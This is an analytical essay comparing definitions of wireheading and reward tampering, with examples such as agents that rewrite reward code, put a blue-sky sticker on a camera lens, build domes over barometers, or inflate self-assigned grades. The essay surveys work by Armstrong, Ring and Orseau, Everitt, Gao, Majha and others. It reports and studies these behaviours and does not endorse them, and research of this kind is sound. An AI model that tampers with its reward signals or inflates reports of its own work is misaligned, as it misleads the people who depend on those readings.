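Metoyer uses "wireheading" for any tampering with an agent's own reward channel, so the agents in those seven runs wireheaded in that sense. Under Armstrong's definition, whether they did depends on how we read "instead of". If the phrase covers the agent's whole performance, they didn't wirehead, because they reached the goal. If it covers each action separately, every reset was wireheading, since a reset opens no doors, and the claim that wireheading is always a failure of alignment is false unless a wasted step counts as such a failure. The runs don't fit Armstrong's definition perfectly, because the needs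 were an aid to learning and the reward for finishing stayed intact. The weather AI that reports thirty units has no such complication, and whether it wireheads also depends on which of the two readings we use.

### Honest mistakes

A maintenance robot knocks a barometer while cleaning it and leaves it stuck at its highest mark. If "manipulates" only means "changes", the robot satisfies Armstrong's definition, because it has disabled a narrow channel without raising the air pressure. Hardly anyone would call this wireheading, and it isn't a Goodhart failure either, because the robot wasn't pursuing a proxy. So "manipulates" has to mean that the agent changes the channel in order to affect the readout.

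A misunderstanding is harder to exclude. Imagine an AI that wants only to do what the weather office wants. It wrongly concludes that the office is trying to set a record and cares only about the readings, so it deliberately sets every barometer to high. Relative to the office's actual goal, this meets every part of the definition of wireheading. Whether it is also a failure of alignment depends on what "alignment" means. Some researchers call an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, so they would call this one aligned but mistaken. It has failed under the other common usage, in which an aligned AI must actually bring about what its operators want.

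Armstrong's inference works only with the second usage, because he infers a failure of alignment directly from an unmet goal. This makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds, because an AI that tries its hardest but can't raise the pressure also leaves that goal unmet.

### An agent built for its counter

Suppose an engineer writes a program whose only objective is the number in its own counter, and the program sets the counter to its maximum. If she wanted a weather AI and expected the counter to track air pressure, the program has wireheaded and is misaligned, even though it pursued exactly the objective she wrote. If she wanted a high number, as in Armstrong's contest for the highest score, the program has not wireheaded and is not misaligned. If she attached no meaning to the counter, the program has not wireheaded, because there was no measurement to take over.

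This differs from how people often talk about reward-maximising agents. When Hibbard compares the delusion box with the rat's lever, he doesn't mention what anyone wanted from the agent. The agent fulfils its own objective perfectly, so Armstrong has to add a goal from outside to call this wireheading, as he did in his reply to avturchin.

Another commenter proposed that wireheading happens when a system learns during training to pursue something about its own workings instead of the objective it was trained on. He excluded agents with such a goal written into their code. This exclusion seems to be a mistake if wireheading is relative to what people want, because an engineer who writes the wrong objective by hand has the same problem as one whose system learns it.

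### True by definition?

In each of these tests, we could keep "always" by adjusting the meaning of "instead of", "manipulates" or "alignment", as we should expect of a claim that is true by definition. If an agent wireheads relative to G only when it does something instead of moving towards G, then any agent that wireheads has failed to serve G. Such a claim is legitimate, but it isn't an argument against someone who defines wireheading as control of the readout and leaves the goal out.

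Armstrong's definition could be tested by whether it sorts cases as people do, but his examples are poorly suited to that test. In all five of his clear cases, we naturally assume that the AI seized the channel and left the pressure unchanged. The contest for the highest score doesn't test the definition either, because the score was itself the goal. He never considers an AI that seizes a channel meant to measure G and achieves G anyway. Without that case, his examples can't show whether an unmet goal is part of what makes us say "wireheading" or just happens to accompany it.

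The word "implicit" creates a further difficulty because descriptions of an implicit goal can differ. Armstrong needs the word because people rarely write down everything they want. For CoastRunners, OpenAI wrote of "the informal goal of finishing the race", DeepMind (2020) gave the intended goal as finishing as quickly as possible, and Armstrong included hitting the targets. The boat achieved part of Armstrong's version and none of DeepMind's. All three descriptions were written after the boat had gone in circles.

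If we may choose the goal after seeing the behaviour, the claim that wireheading is always a failure of alignment can never be false. We could call the AI that raised the pressure by ten units and reported thirty misaligned by saying that the weather office implicitly wanted accurate readings too. To prevent this, we can require evidence of the goal from before the agent acted. OpenAI had put CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, which is good evidence that the researchers cared about racing before they saw what the boat did. Likewise, if the weather office had been using its barometers to issue storm warnings, it did want accurate readings, and the AI failed to provide them.

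But even this wouldn't make the AI a wireheader by Armstrong's definition. It achieved the goal that the barometers were there to measure, though it failed the goal of accuracy. The office had no channel for measuring accuracy, so the AI had none to manipulate.

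## Whose goal sets the standard

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. The 2012 definition that Armstrong wanted to narrow compares two such functions. An agent's true utility depends on the actual state of the world, while its substitute utility is a rougher figure it calculates from its model of the world. The agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a difference between the two, and it wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or seeks such differences.

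The definition first appeared in a post on an online forum. The post explained that agents use substitutes because calculating true utility takes too much computing power. It gave stimulation of the pleasure centre as a substitute for genetic fitness, and brain chemicals as a substitute for happiness. But the examples rely on different standards. Natural selection favours fitness, while people want happiness for themselves, and a person can have plenty of one and little of the other.

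We can't apply the definition until we decide whose utility function is the "true" one. It could be the agent's own, its designer's or an outside observer's. We could also judge the agent as if natural selection had a goal for it.

### Soda, contraception and heroin

One commenter on the post thought the definition made nearly everyone a wirehead, including people who drink diet soda or have sex with contraception. He had read that a man could pay a surrogate mother in India $10,000 to bear his child, and he wondered why he wasn't spending all his money that way. The definition's author replied that the commenter was a wirehead if he considered genetic fitness his true utility function.

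This reply suggests that a person's own opinion determines whether they are wireheading. Another commenter pointed out that, by this standard, he could have electrodes implanted in his brain, sign a statement that this was what he truly valued, and apparently not be wireheading.

The natural answer is that people can be wrong about what they value. A third commenter imagined a man who loves his family but mistakenly believes that he wants them safe only because it makes him happy. A kidnapper offers either to kill the family and make the man believe they are alive, or to give them a billion dollars and make him believe they are dead. The man chooses the first option and is happy for the rest of his life. If he did love his family, he has wireheaded by his own standard, even if he would have endorsed the choice.

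Diet soda shows how natural selection's standard can differ from a person's own. The writer Brian Tomasik describes the brain circuit that makes sugar taste good as a very simple model of the world, which can't distinguish a convincing artificial sweetener from sugar. A person who reads the label knows the difference and buys the soda because she wants the taste without the sugar, so she gets what she wants. Even by natural selection's standard, the verdict isn't obvious, because avoiding sugar may improve the health of someone who already eats too much. Contraception is a clearer case, because it separates the pleasure of sex from reproduction but gives a couple who don't want a child what they want.

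Heroin is a harder case because users often have conflicting desires. One commenter argued that users want to feel good immediately and do, so they aren't exploiting any gap. Another replied that we should look at the desires a person identifies with, and that an addict who cries while injecting is acting against them. He admitted that the line is blurred and that people sometimes identify with foolish ideals.

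A definition based on the agent's own objective may also need to specify when the agent holds that objective. Hibbard wrote in his 2013 note that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee how it would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, which he values now. Addiction would therefore be a failure by his present standard, though perhaps not by the standard he would have afterwards.

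In his comment on the post, Yudkowsky distinguished wireheading in humans from wireheading in AIs. When a human wireheads, he wrote, one part of the personality, usually one that wants simple pleasure, gets what it wants at the expense of another part that has desires about the outside world. An AI that sets its own utility to the maximum has no such conflict. It does exactly what it is defined to do, and it counts as wireheaded only when judged by its programmers' ideals.

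### The delusion box

The agents in Ring and Orseau's thought experiment fit Yudkowsky's description of machines. Their 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divides an agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a delusion box. All the agent's observations of the inner environment pass through the box. At first the box changes nothing, but at each step the agent can send it a program that replaces the real observations with others. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would do so.

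The first is a reward-maximising agent, which can use the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying to use the box gives an expected reward of more than p per step. Working honestly gives less than pr + (1 − p), because the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore try to use the box once p is greater than 1/(2 − r). If honest weather control yields an average reward of 0.6, the weather AI will try to use the box by the time it is about 71 percent sure that there is one.

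The second agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations first satisfy some condition, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose honest work takes ten steps, and the box could display observations that satisfy the condition in three. The box is then worth trying if p is greater than 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128, so a suspicion of under 1 percent is enough. Ring and Orseau call this a goal-seeking agent, and a commenter on the 2012 post objected to the name. A programmer who wants a job done usually wants more than the observations that normally go with it.

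The third agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce something easy to predict. The fourth gets utility by ruling out hypotheses about its environment. Observations it wrote itself would teach it very little, so it has a reason to leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau argue that this knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. Their argument covers only a version that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They describe all these results as statements with supporting arguments, which are less rigorous than theorems with proofs.

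They write that an agent that finds such a shortcut is, from its own perspective, "just doing its job", although it probably fails at the task its designers wanted. This is true of the first three agents. But an agent that avoids the box may also fail at that task. A knowledge-seeking weather AI would not tamper with the barometers, but it would produce whatever weather it could learn most from, and the weather office would still not get the high pressure it wanted.

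The word "delusion" is also misleading for the reward-maximising agent. Ring and Orseau point out that this agent needs to replace only its reward, so it still receives all its other information about the world. The weather AI could collect the maximum reward while it watched the barometers fall, without being deceived about anything.

### A utility function over the world

The first three agents use the box because their utility depends only on what they observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model's state. He illustrated this with two small examples.

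In the simpler case, a feature of the environment is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the feature's next value. If it keeps watching, it can be certain of three predictions in every four and has an even chance of getting the other right, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its observations, but if it always does this, it can no longer observe the feature and averages only 0.5, so it has a reason to keep its observations accurate.

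Ring and Orseau's third agent also makes predictions, but it uses the box because it succeeds by predicting its observations, which it can write for itself. Hibbard's agent succeeds by predicting something behind its observations, and the box doesn't change that.

Hibbard did not prove that every agent of this kind will avoid self-delusion. He noted that the motive he described does not apply if the environment is fully predictable and the agent has learned an accurate model of it, because further observations then have no value to the agent. The method also requires some assumptions about the environment in advance. A designer who wants John Smith to be healthy has to give the agent a description of John Smith and of health. The agent must then match these to something in the model it learns, and the match may fail.

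So Hibbard's solution still depends on the designer's goal. The designer chooses the feature that matters and writes it into the agent, and if this works, the agent's objective matches the designer's goal. Yudkowsky recommended much the same approach, using the example of gliders, small patterns that travel across a simulated grid called the Game of Life. He doubted that anyone could make an AI maximise the number of gliders on the whole grid by having it maximise some quantity on its own screen. The AI would have to use the screen to update a model of the grid, then count the gliders in the model. Even then, he warned, small design errors could lead to wireheading.

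One such error is to choose the wrong feature of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an example of a utility function that depends on the state of the world and still favors self-delusion. The state consists of an inner state, which includes things like the position of the pieces on a chessboard, and a rule, *d*, that converts the reward a human evaluator gives into the reward the agent observes. Normally *d* leaves the reward unchanged. Suppose the agent's utility in state *s* is *d*(*u*′(*s*)), where *u*′(*s*) is the reward before conversion. If the agent changes *d* so that it always gives 1, its utility really is 1, however badly it plays.

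The weather AI could have the same fault. The average reading of the country's barometers is as much a feature of the world as atmospheric pressure is. An AI that values the average reading could have a perfect model of the country, including the domes, and build them because it correctly predicts their effect on that average.

Everitt and Hutter also show that if utility depends only on the inner state, the agent gains nothing by altering *d*, because two actions that differ only in their effect on *d* have the same expected utility. But somebody has to decide which part of the world is the inner state. In their set-up, delusion is a departure from the reward that a human with the "true" utility function would give, so "true" refers to that human's standard, and an agent that values *d*(*u*′(*s*)) doesn't fail by its own standard.

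### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that would give a person the best possible experiences for the rest of her life, none of them real. Everitt and Hutter draw a comparison with their own agents, writing that an agent that maximises reward would enter the machine and one with a utility function over states of the world would not. By their own example, the second claim holds only if the agent's utility doesn't depend on the state of its sensors.

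Nozick offered the experience machine as an objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well. He thought a life inside it would be worse than a real one. A consistent hedonist can answer that someone who enters has lost nothing of value, because pleasure is itself the goal and not a proxy for something else that the machine might fail to provide.

Many people say they would stay out of Nozick's machine, which suggests that they want something besides pleasant experiences. But their reluctance is hard to interpret. Commenters on the 2012 post suggested that people might simply prefer the life they already have, or that they mainly dislike being cut off from others and would enter a machine they could share with family and friends. If the second suggestion is right, entering Nozick's machine would be a failure by most people's own standard, but entering the shared one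 might not be.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, applies the hedonist's answer to AI. She argues that reinforcement learning works by the same logic as hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by how much pleasure it produces. On this logic, an agent told to maximise reward may use whatever method produces the most. When it finds a method its designer didn't intend, we call this a hack, but "it really isn't negative from an agent's perspective." It becomes negative only when we apply an outside standard, such as what the designer wanted. Roff compares the agent with a man who plays the children's game push-pin and ignores his children. She argues that we can object only by naming another goal he ought to pursue.

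One weakness of the comparison is that utilitarians count everyone's pleasure, so the unhappiness of the man's children already counts against his game. Utilitarians could also object to the experience machine if the person entering it left others worse off. An agent that collects only its own reward is closer to an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure, and Roff herself says that utilitarianism is not a form of egoism. Her main point holds for an agent with a single objective, but not for people in general. The family man in the kidnapper's story fails by his own standard when he gives up his family for a happy illusion.

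### One act, four verdicts

We can apply all four standards to the hungry rat that stopped for electric stimulation halfway along the platform and never went on to its food. The rat had no designer, so the experimenters who built the apparatus have to take that role.

| Standard | What it asks for | Has the rat failed? |
|---|---|---|
| The rat's own objective | Unclear: perhaps the stimulation, perhaps food | Only if it was after the food |
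| The experimenters' goal | Finding out whether the stimulation attracts a hungry rat | No |
| Natural selection's | Surviving and leaving offspring | Yes, if it goes on like this |
| An onlooker's | For a visitor who wants hungry animals to eat: a meal | Yes |

The last row would change if the visitor were a hedonist who cared only about how the rat felt. The table also shows how the rat's case differs from the weather AI's. The experimenters wanted to see what the rat would do, so nothing it did could disappoint them, but the weather office wanted a particular result.

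### Does any standard come first?

If the agent's own objective sets the standard, a reward-maximising agent that seizes its reward never wireheads, even though that is the case the word usually describes in AI. This standard might still seem the fairest, because it doesn't judge the agent by somebody else's wishes. We could keep it and say that only people and animals with conflicting desires can wirehead, but we would then need another word for what worries the weather office.

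Natural selection's standard has the opposite fault, because it counts every couple who use contraception as wireheads. If evolution has no purposes, as Burgess holds, its "goal" is also only a figure of speech.

For AI, using the designer's goal as the standard gives most of the verdicts people expect. But it can be unclear who the designer is when an engineer builds the system and an office pays for it, and the two may want different things. Failing the designer also isn't always bad. Suppose a saboteur builds an AI to destroy harvests with storms and rewards it according to a storm counter. The AI rewrites the counter and leaves the weather alone. It has wireheaded relative to the saboteur's goal, but this is good for the farmers. Roff's word "negative" covers both an unmet goal and harm, but in this case the goal is unmet and there is no harm.

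An onlooker can want anything, so if every onlooker's standard counted, nearly every seizure of a readout would be wireheading by someone's standard. But some onlookers have a real stake. The inspector whom the AI tricked into pressing the button, for example, had reason to complain even though the builders got what they wanted.

Asking who relies on the readout may help identify whose goal sets the standard. The weather office uses its barometers to learn about the atmosphere, and the family man treats his happiness as a sign that his family is safe. Both lose their guide when an agent takes control of it. A reward-maximising agent doesn't use its reward as a guide to anything else, and natural selection doesn't use readings at all. An onlooker's standard matters when he relies on the readout too, as a farmer does if he plans his harvest by the published pressure.

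This rule won't always pick out a single goal. The office may want high pressure while the farmer only wants an accurate report. The AI that raised the pressure by ten units and reported thirty gave the office what it wanted and misled the farmer. So we still have to define wireheading relative to somebody's goal, though the rule explains why some goals are more worth asking about than others.

### When the agent's objective is unclear

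Designers of idealised agents write the agents' objectives as formulas, but a trained neural network usually contains no such formula. Training reinforces behaviour that earned reward, but the network needn't end up with reward as its aim. In a roughly similar way, natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. *Embedded Agency* raises a related problem, in which an agent's own reasoning may create intelligent subsystems. The agent has to keep them weak, contain them or align them with its goals, because they don't automatically share those goals.

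Suppose the office trains its weather AI in a country where the barometers always work. Real pressure, barometer readings and reward rise together throughout training, so the AI could learn to aim at any of them. If it aims at real pressure, it will leave the barometers alone even when domes would earn it more reward. Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't apply to that AI, because they assume an agent whose utility is its reward. If it aims at high readings, it will build the domes and succeed by its own standard.

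The AI may also have no single aim, and behave as if it wanted one thing in some situations and something else in others. A commenter raised a similar worry about the 2012 definition, asking what "true utility" could mean for a brain-like AI that nobody had given an explicit utility function. The definition's author, replying to someone else who doubted that people have exact utility functions, suggested that as a last resort we can always pretend an agent gave a utility of 1 to whatever it brought about and 0 to everything else. But every agent succeeds perfectly by that function, so none could wirehead.

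The designer's standard works better for an AI that has no settled aim, because the office can know what it wanted without knowing what the AI wanted. But we still need some purpose on the agent's part to distinguish wireheading from the maintenance robot's accident.

The purpose may be very limited. We can ask whether the AI would still have built the domes if they hadn't affected the readings. An AI with no settled overall aim might still give a clear result on that test. It is harder to classify the language models that overrated their own summaries when their grades didn't affect their reward. They raised the readout, but training hadn't rewarded them for doing so, and they may just have been poor judges of their own work.

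## Definitions by where and how the agent intervenes

Several definitions of wireheading separate the part of the world that the AI should act on from the machinery that turns the state of the world into a reward. Under these definitions, an AI wireheads when it gets its reward by acting on the machinery. They rely on the fact that an engineer can see which parts of the equipment an AI has touched without knowing what the AI is aiming at or what its builders wanted.

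We can test these definitions on an example. A weather office wants its AI to clear the sky, and rewards it according to the percentage of clear sky reported by a roof camera. The true figure is 80, but dirt on the lens looks like cloud and lowers every reading by 20 points, so the camera reports 60. The AI can take one of three actions. Dispersing some cloud raises the true figure to 90 and the reading to 70. Wiping the lens raises the reading to 80. Covering the lens with a sticker that shows blue sky raises the reading to 100. The sticker looks like a plain case of wireheading and the wiping looks like a repair, so a good definition should distinguish them.

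### Drawing the routes

Researchers who define wireheading by where and how the agent intervenes often draw the set-up as a causal influence diagram, made of nodes joined by arrows. A square node is a decision the agent makes, a diamond is a quantity it tries to maximise, and a circle is any other variable. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. A full model also gives the probability of each value of a circle or diamond, given the nodes that point to it. The agent then chooses a policy for its decisions.

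In the diagram for the roof camera, arrows run from the AI's action to the sky and to the lens. Both have arrows to the reading, which has an arrow to the reward. So the AI can affect its reward through either the sky or the lens.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test for whether an agent has a reason to control a variable X. The test compares the agent's expected utility under an optimal policy, E[U], with its expected utility if only X were changed, to the value X_d it would have had under some other decision *d*. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] for every optimal policy.

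The AI's best action is to use the sticker, which makes the camera read 100. If the lens were as it would have been had the AI done nothing, the camera would read 60, so the AI has an incentive to control the lens. But if the sky were as it would have been had the AI dispersed some cloud, the camera would still read 100, so the AI has no incentive to control the sky when the sticker is available.

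The paper proves that a diagram allows an incentive of this kind on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Such a path shows only that the incentive is possible, and whether it exists depends on the numbers filled into the diagram. The sky, for example, lies on such a path, but the AI has no reason to change it.

This test improves on asking what the agent has touched. If the maintenance robot's reward didn't depend on the barometer, the robot had no incentive to knock it, because no path led from the barometer to the reward. But the test doesn't distinguish between wiping the lens and covering it. If the office takes the stickers away, the AI's best action is to wipe the lens, and it still has an incentive to change the lens because the reading would otherwise be 60. The diagram represents both wiping and covering with the same arrow from the action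 to the lens.

### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to divide reward tampering into two types. The reward function is the program that converts information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with this program, for example by rewriting its code, or with the information fed into it. For the weather AI, changing the code that turns a camera reading into a reward would be function tampering, and the sticker would be input tampering.

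They illustrate both with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. In the first version, the agent can change the reward function itself. One square switches the value of each diamond between −1 and +1, and another does the same for rocks. A third square holds a user, who resets both values to the intended ones when the agent visits. At the start, the function wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both values to +1 and push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

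In the second version, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only four squares. The agent can add a fake diamond to the view by visiting a special square, and the fake stays in view wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

The diagrams show where the reward function and its inputs are, but the definitions of tampering also depend on what the designers assumed. When designers install a reward function, they assume that certain conditions will hold, and they hope that under those conditions it will match the function they intended. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. On the grid, one condition is that the agent doesn't walk around the user. Walking around the user alters nothing, but it counts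 as tampering because the designers expected the user to correct the mistake about rocks.

Everitt and colleagues accept that nobody could detect this kind of tampering in a standard Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, because it contains only states, actions and rewards. If we treated the same grid as an ordinary puzzle in which stepping on a square makes rocks valuable, stepping on it would be good play. Stepping on the square becomes tampering once we interpret the square as part of a reward function and add the designers' conditions.

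The definition of input tampering needs a similar addition. An agent tampers with its inputs if it changes the relation between the world and the observation "beyond its intended range of variation". An agent that shares a camera with its reward function changes what the camera shows when it turns its head, but this is usually permissible.

This definition classifies the roof camera example correctly. The office presumably intended the lens to be clean, so wiping it brings the camera back within its intended range, and the sticker takes it outside that range. But the classification depends on what the office intended. If the office had smeared the lens on purpose so that thin haze would count as cloud, wiping it would be tampering.

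However, the intention is about the camera rather than the weather. An office that wanted cloudy skies could have installed the same camera with the same intended range. So the definition depends on somebody's purposes, but not on the intended goal.

### Four types of misbehaviour

The AI researcher Leo Gao makes finer distinctions in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, and reserves the word "wireheading" for interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm.

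| Gao's term | What the agent does | An example for the weather AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Arranges the world to get a high reward in a way its creators didn't intend | Lets the air pressure fall so that it can earn a reward for raising it again |
| Input tampering | Makes the reward function see what it would see in a desirable world | Puts a sticker of blue sky on the lens |
| Reward function tampering | Changes the reward function | Rewrites the code that turns readings into rewards |
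| Wireheading | Tampers directly with the reward signal | Sets the reward counter to its maximum |

The types require different kinds of access. A chess program that can't touch its own computer can still game a badly written score. It can also tamper with inputs if the reward function receives information about only part of the board. The last two types require what Gao calls an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it acts on. He adds that an agent that games its specification cares about the real world in the wrong way, while agents of the other types don't care about it.

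Gao's categories don't match those of Everitt and colleagues. His examples of wireheading are setting the reward register and taking drugs that act on the dopamine system. Everitt and colleagues include a program's output as well as its code when they discuss function tampering, and they list Olds and Milner's rats as an example. An agent that sets a reward counter to its maximum has therefore tampered with the reward function under Everitt and colleagues' scheme, but with something downstream of it under Gao's. The difference matters little for safety, but it means that people who define wireheading by where the agent intervenes can still disagree about where a given intervention takes place.

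Gao's definitions also differ in how much they rely on assumptions about what people want. The first refers to what the creators intended, and the second to a desirable state of the world. The last two refer only to a component, so an engineer could check whether they apply by using a wiring diagram. His narrow sense of "wireheading" is therefore the closest of the four to a goal-free definition, but it doesn't cover the sticker example.

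Even this narrow sense has the dirty-lens problem. Suppose a frayed wire garbles the reward signal, and the AI solders the wire. This repair changes the reward signal directly, so to exclude it we have to rely on the word "tampers", which Gao doesn't define.

### An agent that cannot reach its own parts

Another approach compares the agent with a version of itself that has no access to its own machinery. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) start from AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards, but it can't change its own machinery. They call such an agent dualistic.

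They then draw diagrams of agents whose parts belong to the environment. A green arrow from the action to the state of the world marks the influence the designers intended. Red arrows mark unintended influence on the reward signal, the reward function, the observation and the procedure that produces observations. When the reward depends on what the agent believes, further red arrows lead to its beliefs and to its method of updating them. The agent has a reason to exert an unintended influence only if doing so can affect its reward. In their first diagram, the observation has no effect on the reward, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying the observation.

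The formal definition compares policies. An agent is partially embedded if its action has a causal arrow to anything besides the state. For an environment *q*, let Π(*q*) be the set of all possible policies, D(*q*) the policies of the dualistic agent and P(*q*) those of the partially embedded one. An environment is "non-simple" if Π(*q*) is equal to neither D(*q*) nor P(*q*). A partially embedded agent is then wirehead-vulnerable if

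D(*q*) ≠ P(*q*) for each non-simple environment *q*,

and strongly wirehead-vulnerable if D(*q*) and P(*q*) have no policy in common in any such environment.

This definition doesn't mention a goal, although the paper's introduction describes wireheading as getting maximal reward "without solving the designer's goal". It also leaves unclear which policies P(*q*) contains. If P(*q*) contains every policy open to the embedded agent, access to extra parts could change the set even if the agent would never use them. The abstract refers to agents that choose to behave differently, so the sets are better read as containing the policies that each agent might choose.

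The words "for each" also make the definition too strict. An agent might seize its reward in every non-simple environment except one, where it has no opportunity to do so and behaves like its dualistic counterpart. Under the definition, this agent isn't vulnerable to wireheading. Replacing "for each" with "for some" would come closer to what people mean by vulnerable.

Majha and colleagues tested the idea in simulation with an approximation of AIXI on small grids. A blue square replaced the agent's reward signal with the largest number the software could safely store, roughly 10¹⁶. Other versions of the square altered the reward function, the observation or the procedure that produced observations. With limited computing power, the agents didn't always find the opportunity, but they took it consistently once they planned far enough ahead. The experiment supports the claim that reward-maximising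 agents use such opportunities, but it can't support the definition because every blue square was an obvious cheat.

Cases are harder when access to its own parts makes the agent behave better. Suppose the weather AI expects rain to blur its camera and builds a small shelter over the camera. A dualistic counterpart, whose camera nothing can touch, would not build one. The embedded AI's behavior differs from its counterpart's in that it protects its measurement.

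The lens raises the same difficulty. Under the paper's definition, an embedded agent is wireheading if it acts on anything other than the state, so wiping the lens counts if the lens is part of the observation procedure. By the paper's own account, the definition may wrongly include desirable corrections, such as an agent improving the way it collects observations. This exception is serious because a real-world agent will often need to clean, repair or recalibrate its sensors.

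### Actions that work through the world

Africa and Ting start from the innocent actions. Let O(*o* | *s*′, *a*) be the probability that the agent observes *o* when it takes action *a* and the world ends up in state *s*′. An action is task-focused if

O(*o* | *s*′, *a*) = O(*o* | *s*′),

which means that once we know the state of the world, knowing the action tells us nothing more about the observation. An agent wireheads when it selects any other action in order to exploit the way observations arise.

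If we take the state to be the sky, dispersing cloud is task-focused, because it changes the reading only by changing the sky. Wiping the lens and covering it with a sticker are not task-focused, because both bypass the state. The sky stays 80 percent clear, but the reading goes to 80 if the AI wipes the lens and to 100 if it covers it. The phrase "in order to exploit" doesn't separate these two actions either, since a reward-maximising AI would wipe the lens for the same reason that it would use a sticker.

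The definition leads to the earlier dominance result, in which a task-focused action could earn at most 0.6. If that maximum is *r* instead, the same proof shows that wireheading from the start yields at least 1 − *r* more than taking a task-focused action first.

On the roof, the dirt keeps the reading at 80 or below even under a perfectly clear sky. If we divide readings by 100 to get rewards, *r* is 0.8, and using the sticker earns at least 0.2 more than honest work. If the lens is clean and the AI can keep the sky completely clear, honest work can also earn 1, and the result no longer applies. Wiping the lens, which the definition groups with the sticker, therefore removes part of the incentive to use the sticker.

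The example also shows a gap in the definition. A sticker on the lens will affect tomorrow's reading whatever the AI does tomorrow, but O depends only on the latest action and the resulting state. To represent a lasting sticker, the modeller has to include the lens's condition in the state. Applying the sticker then changes the state, which determines the reading, so covering the lens and wiping it both become task-focused. If the state omits the lens's condition, neither action is task-focused.

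### Grades that set their own reward

Africa and Ting experimented with language models that grade themselves, so the model writes its own readout. The three tasks were summarizing news, doing sums, and deciding whether a film review was positive or negative.

In two conditions, the models received identical prompts and graded their own answers. Their grades set the reward in one condition and an outside score set it in the other, so a difference between the two should come from the link between grade and reward. In the third condition, the control, the models answered without grading themselves.

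When the grade was the reward, it exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 on film reviews, far less than on summaries. When the grade didn't affect the reward, models barely overrated their work on reviews and sums, and sometimes underrated it. Africa and Ting suspect that models turn to a guaranteed high grade sooner when the task is ambiguous and they are likely to do badly. Mistral's results on sums loosely fit this explanation, since it still got most of them right. The study covered only two fairly small models and three tasks, so the explanation is still a guess.

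The experiment gives good evidence that models inflate grades when the grades earn reward, but it fits the definition of a task-focused action poorly. A model can attach any grade to a given summary, so the observation depends on what the model writes and never on the summary alone. An accurate grade therefore bypasses the state just as an inflated one does. To apply their dominance result, Africa and Ting treat honest grading as the limited alternative that wireheading beats, but honest and inflated grades affect the reward in the same way and differ only in accuracy.

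Metoyer's agents raise a different problem for definitions by place. Using Everitt's categories, Metoyer classes the action that resets an agent's needs as input tampering, because it changes the inputs to the reward function but not the function itself. An agent that uses the reset more than five times per attempt is labelled a "tamper-looper". But the agents that failed their task with the reset available had learned very little, and chose among their seven actions almost at random. An agent that chose entirely at random would use the reset about 91 times in a full attempt of 640 steps, so it would get the label without having any tendency to seek the reset out.

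### What the domes get past

Wiping the lens shows that these definitions can include too much. They can also leave out a central case of wireheading, the small domes from *Defining AI wireheading*. An AI that builds the domes changes only the air, which is part of the world, and leaves the instruments, wires and code alone, so building them is task-focused by Africa and Ting's definition.

For the same reason, they didn't count it as wireheading when the robot hand blocked the camera's view. The hand was part of the scene, and the camera showed the scene as it was.

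Everitt and colleagues noticed this difficulty and point out in a footnote that a camera always shows whatever is in front of it. If an agent holds up a photograph to the camera, the relation between the whole state of the world and the camera's image hasn't changed, because the photograph is now part of that state. So they define input tampering by the relation between the observation and the features of the world that matter for the task. The photograph breaks the relation between the camera's image and the diamonds. The domes likewise break the relation between the readings and the pressure of the open atmosphere.

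This repair works, but it changes the kind of definition, because tracing the agent's actions through the equipment is no longer enough to find the tampering. Someone first has to specify what the readings should reflect. If the office had specified the pressure of the air next to the barometers, the AI with the domes would have raised the quantity it was supposed to raise.

Everitt and colleagues' definition requires naming a feature but not the direction in which anyone wants it to move, which is less than stating a goal. They do call such features "task-relevant", which suggests that the task comes first, and in practice it usually will.

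### Who draws the diagram?

Whether an action counts as wireheading can depend on where the modeller draws the line between the state and the observation, which Majha and colleagues concede is a difficult choice. They loosely take observations to be the part of the world that directly affects the agent's sensors. Suppose an AI builds a dome around a barometer. On that reading, the air inside the dome belongs to the observation because it presses on the barometer, so building the dome is wireheading. It isn't wireheading if we count all air as part of the state.

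In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues try to replace some of these choices with experiments. They say that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, and use this to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

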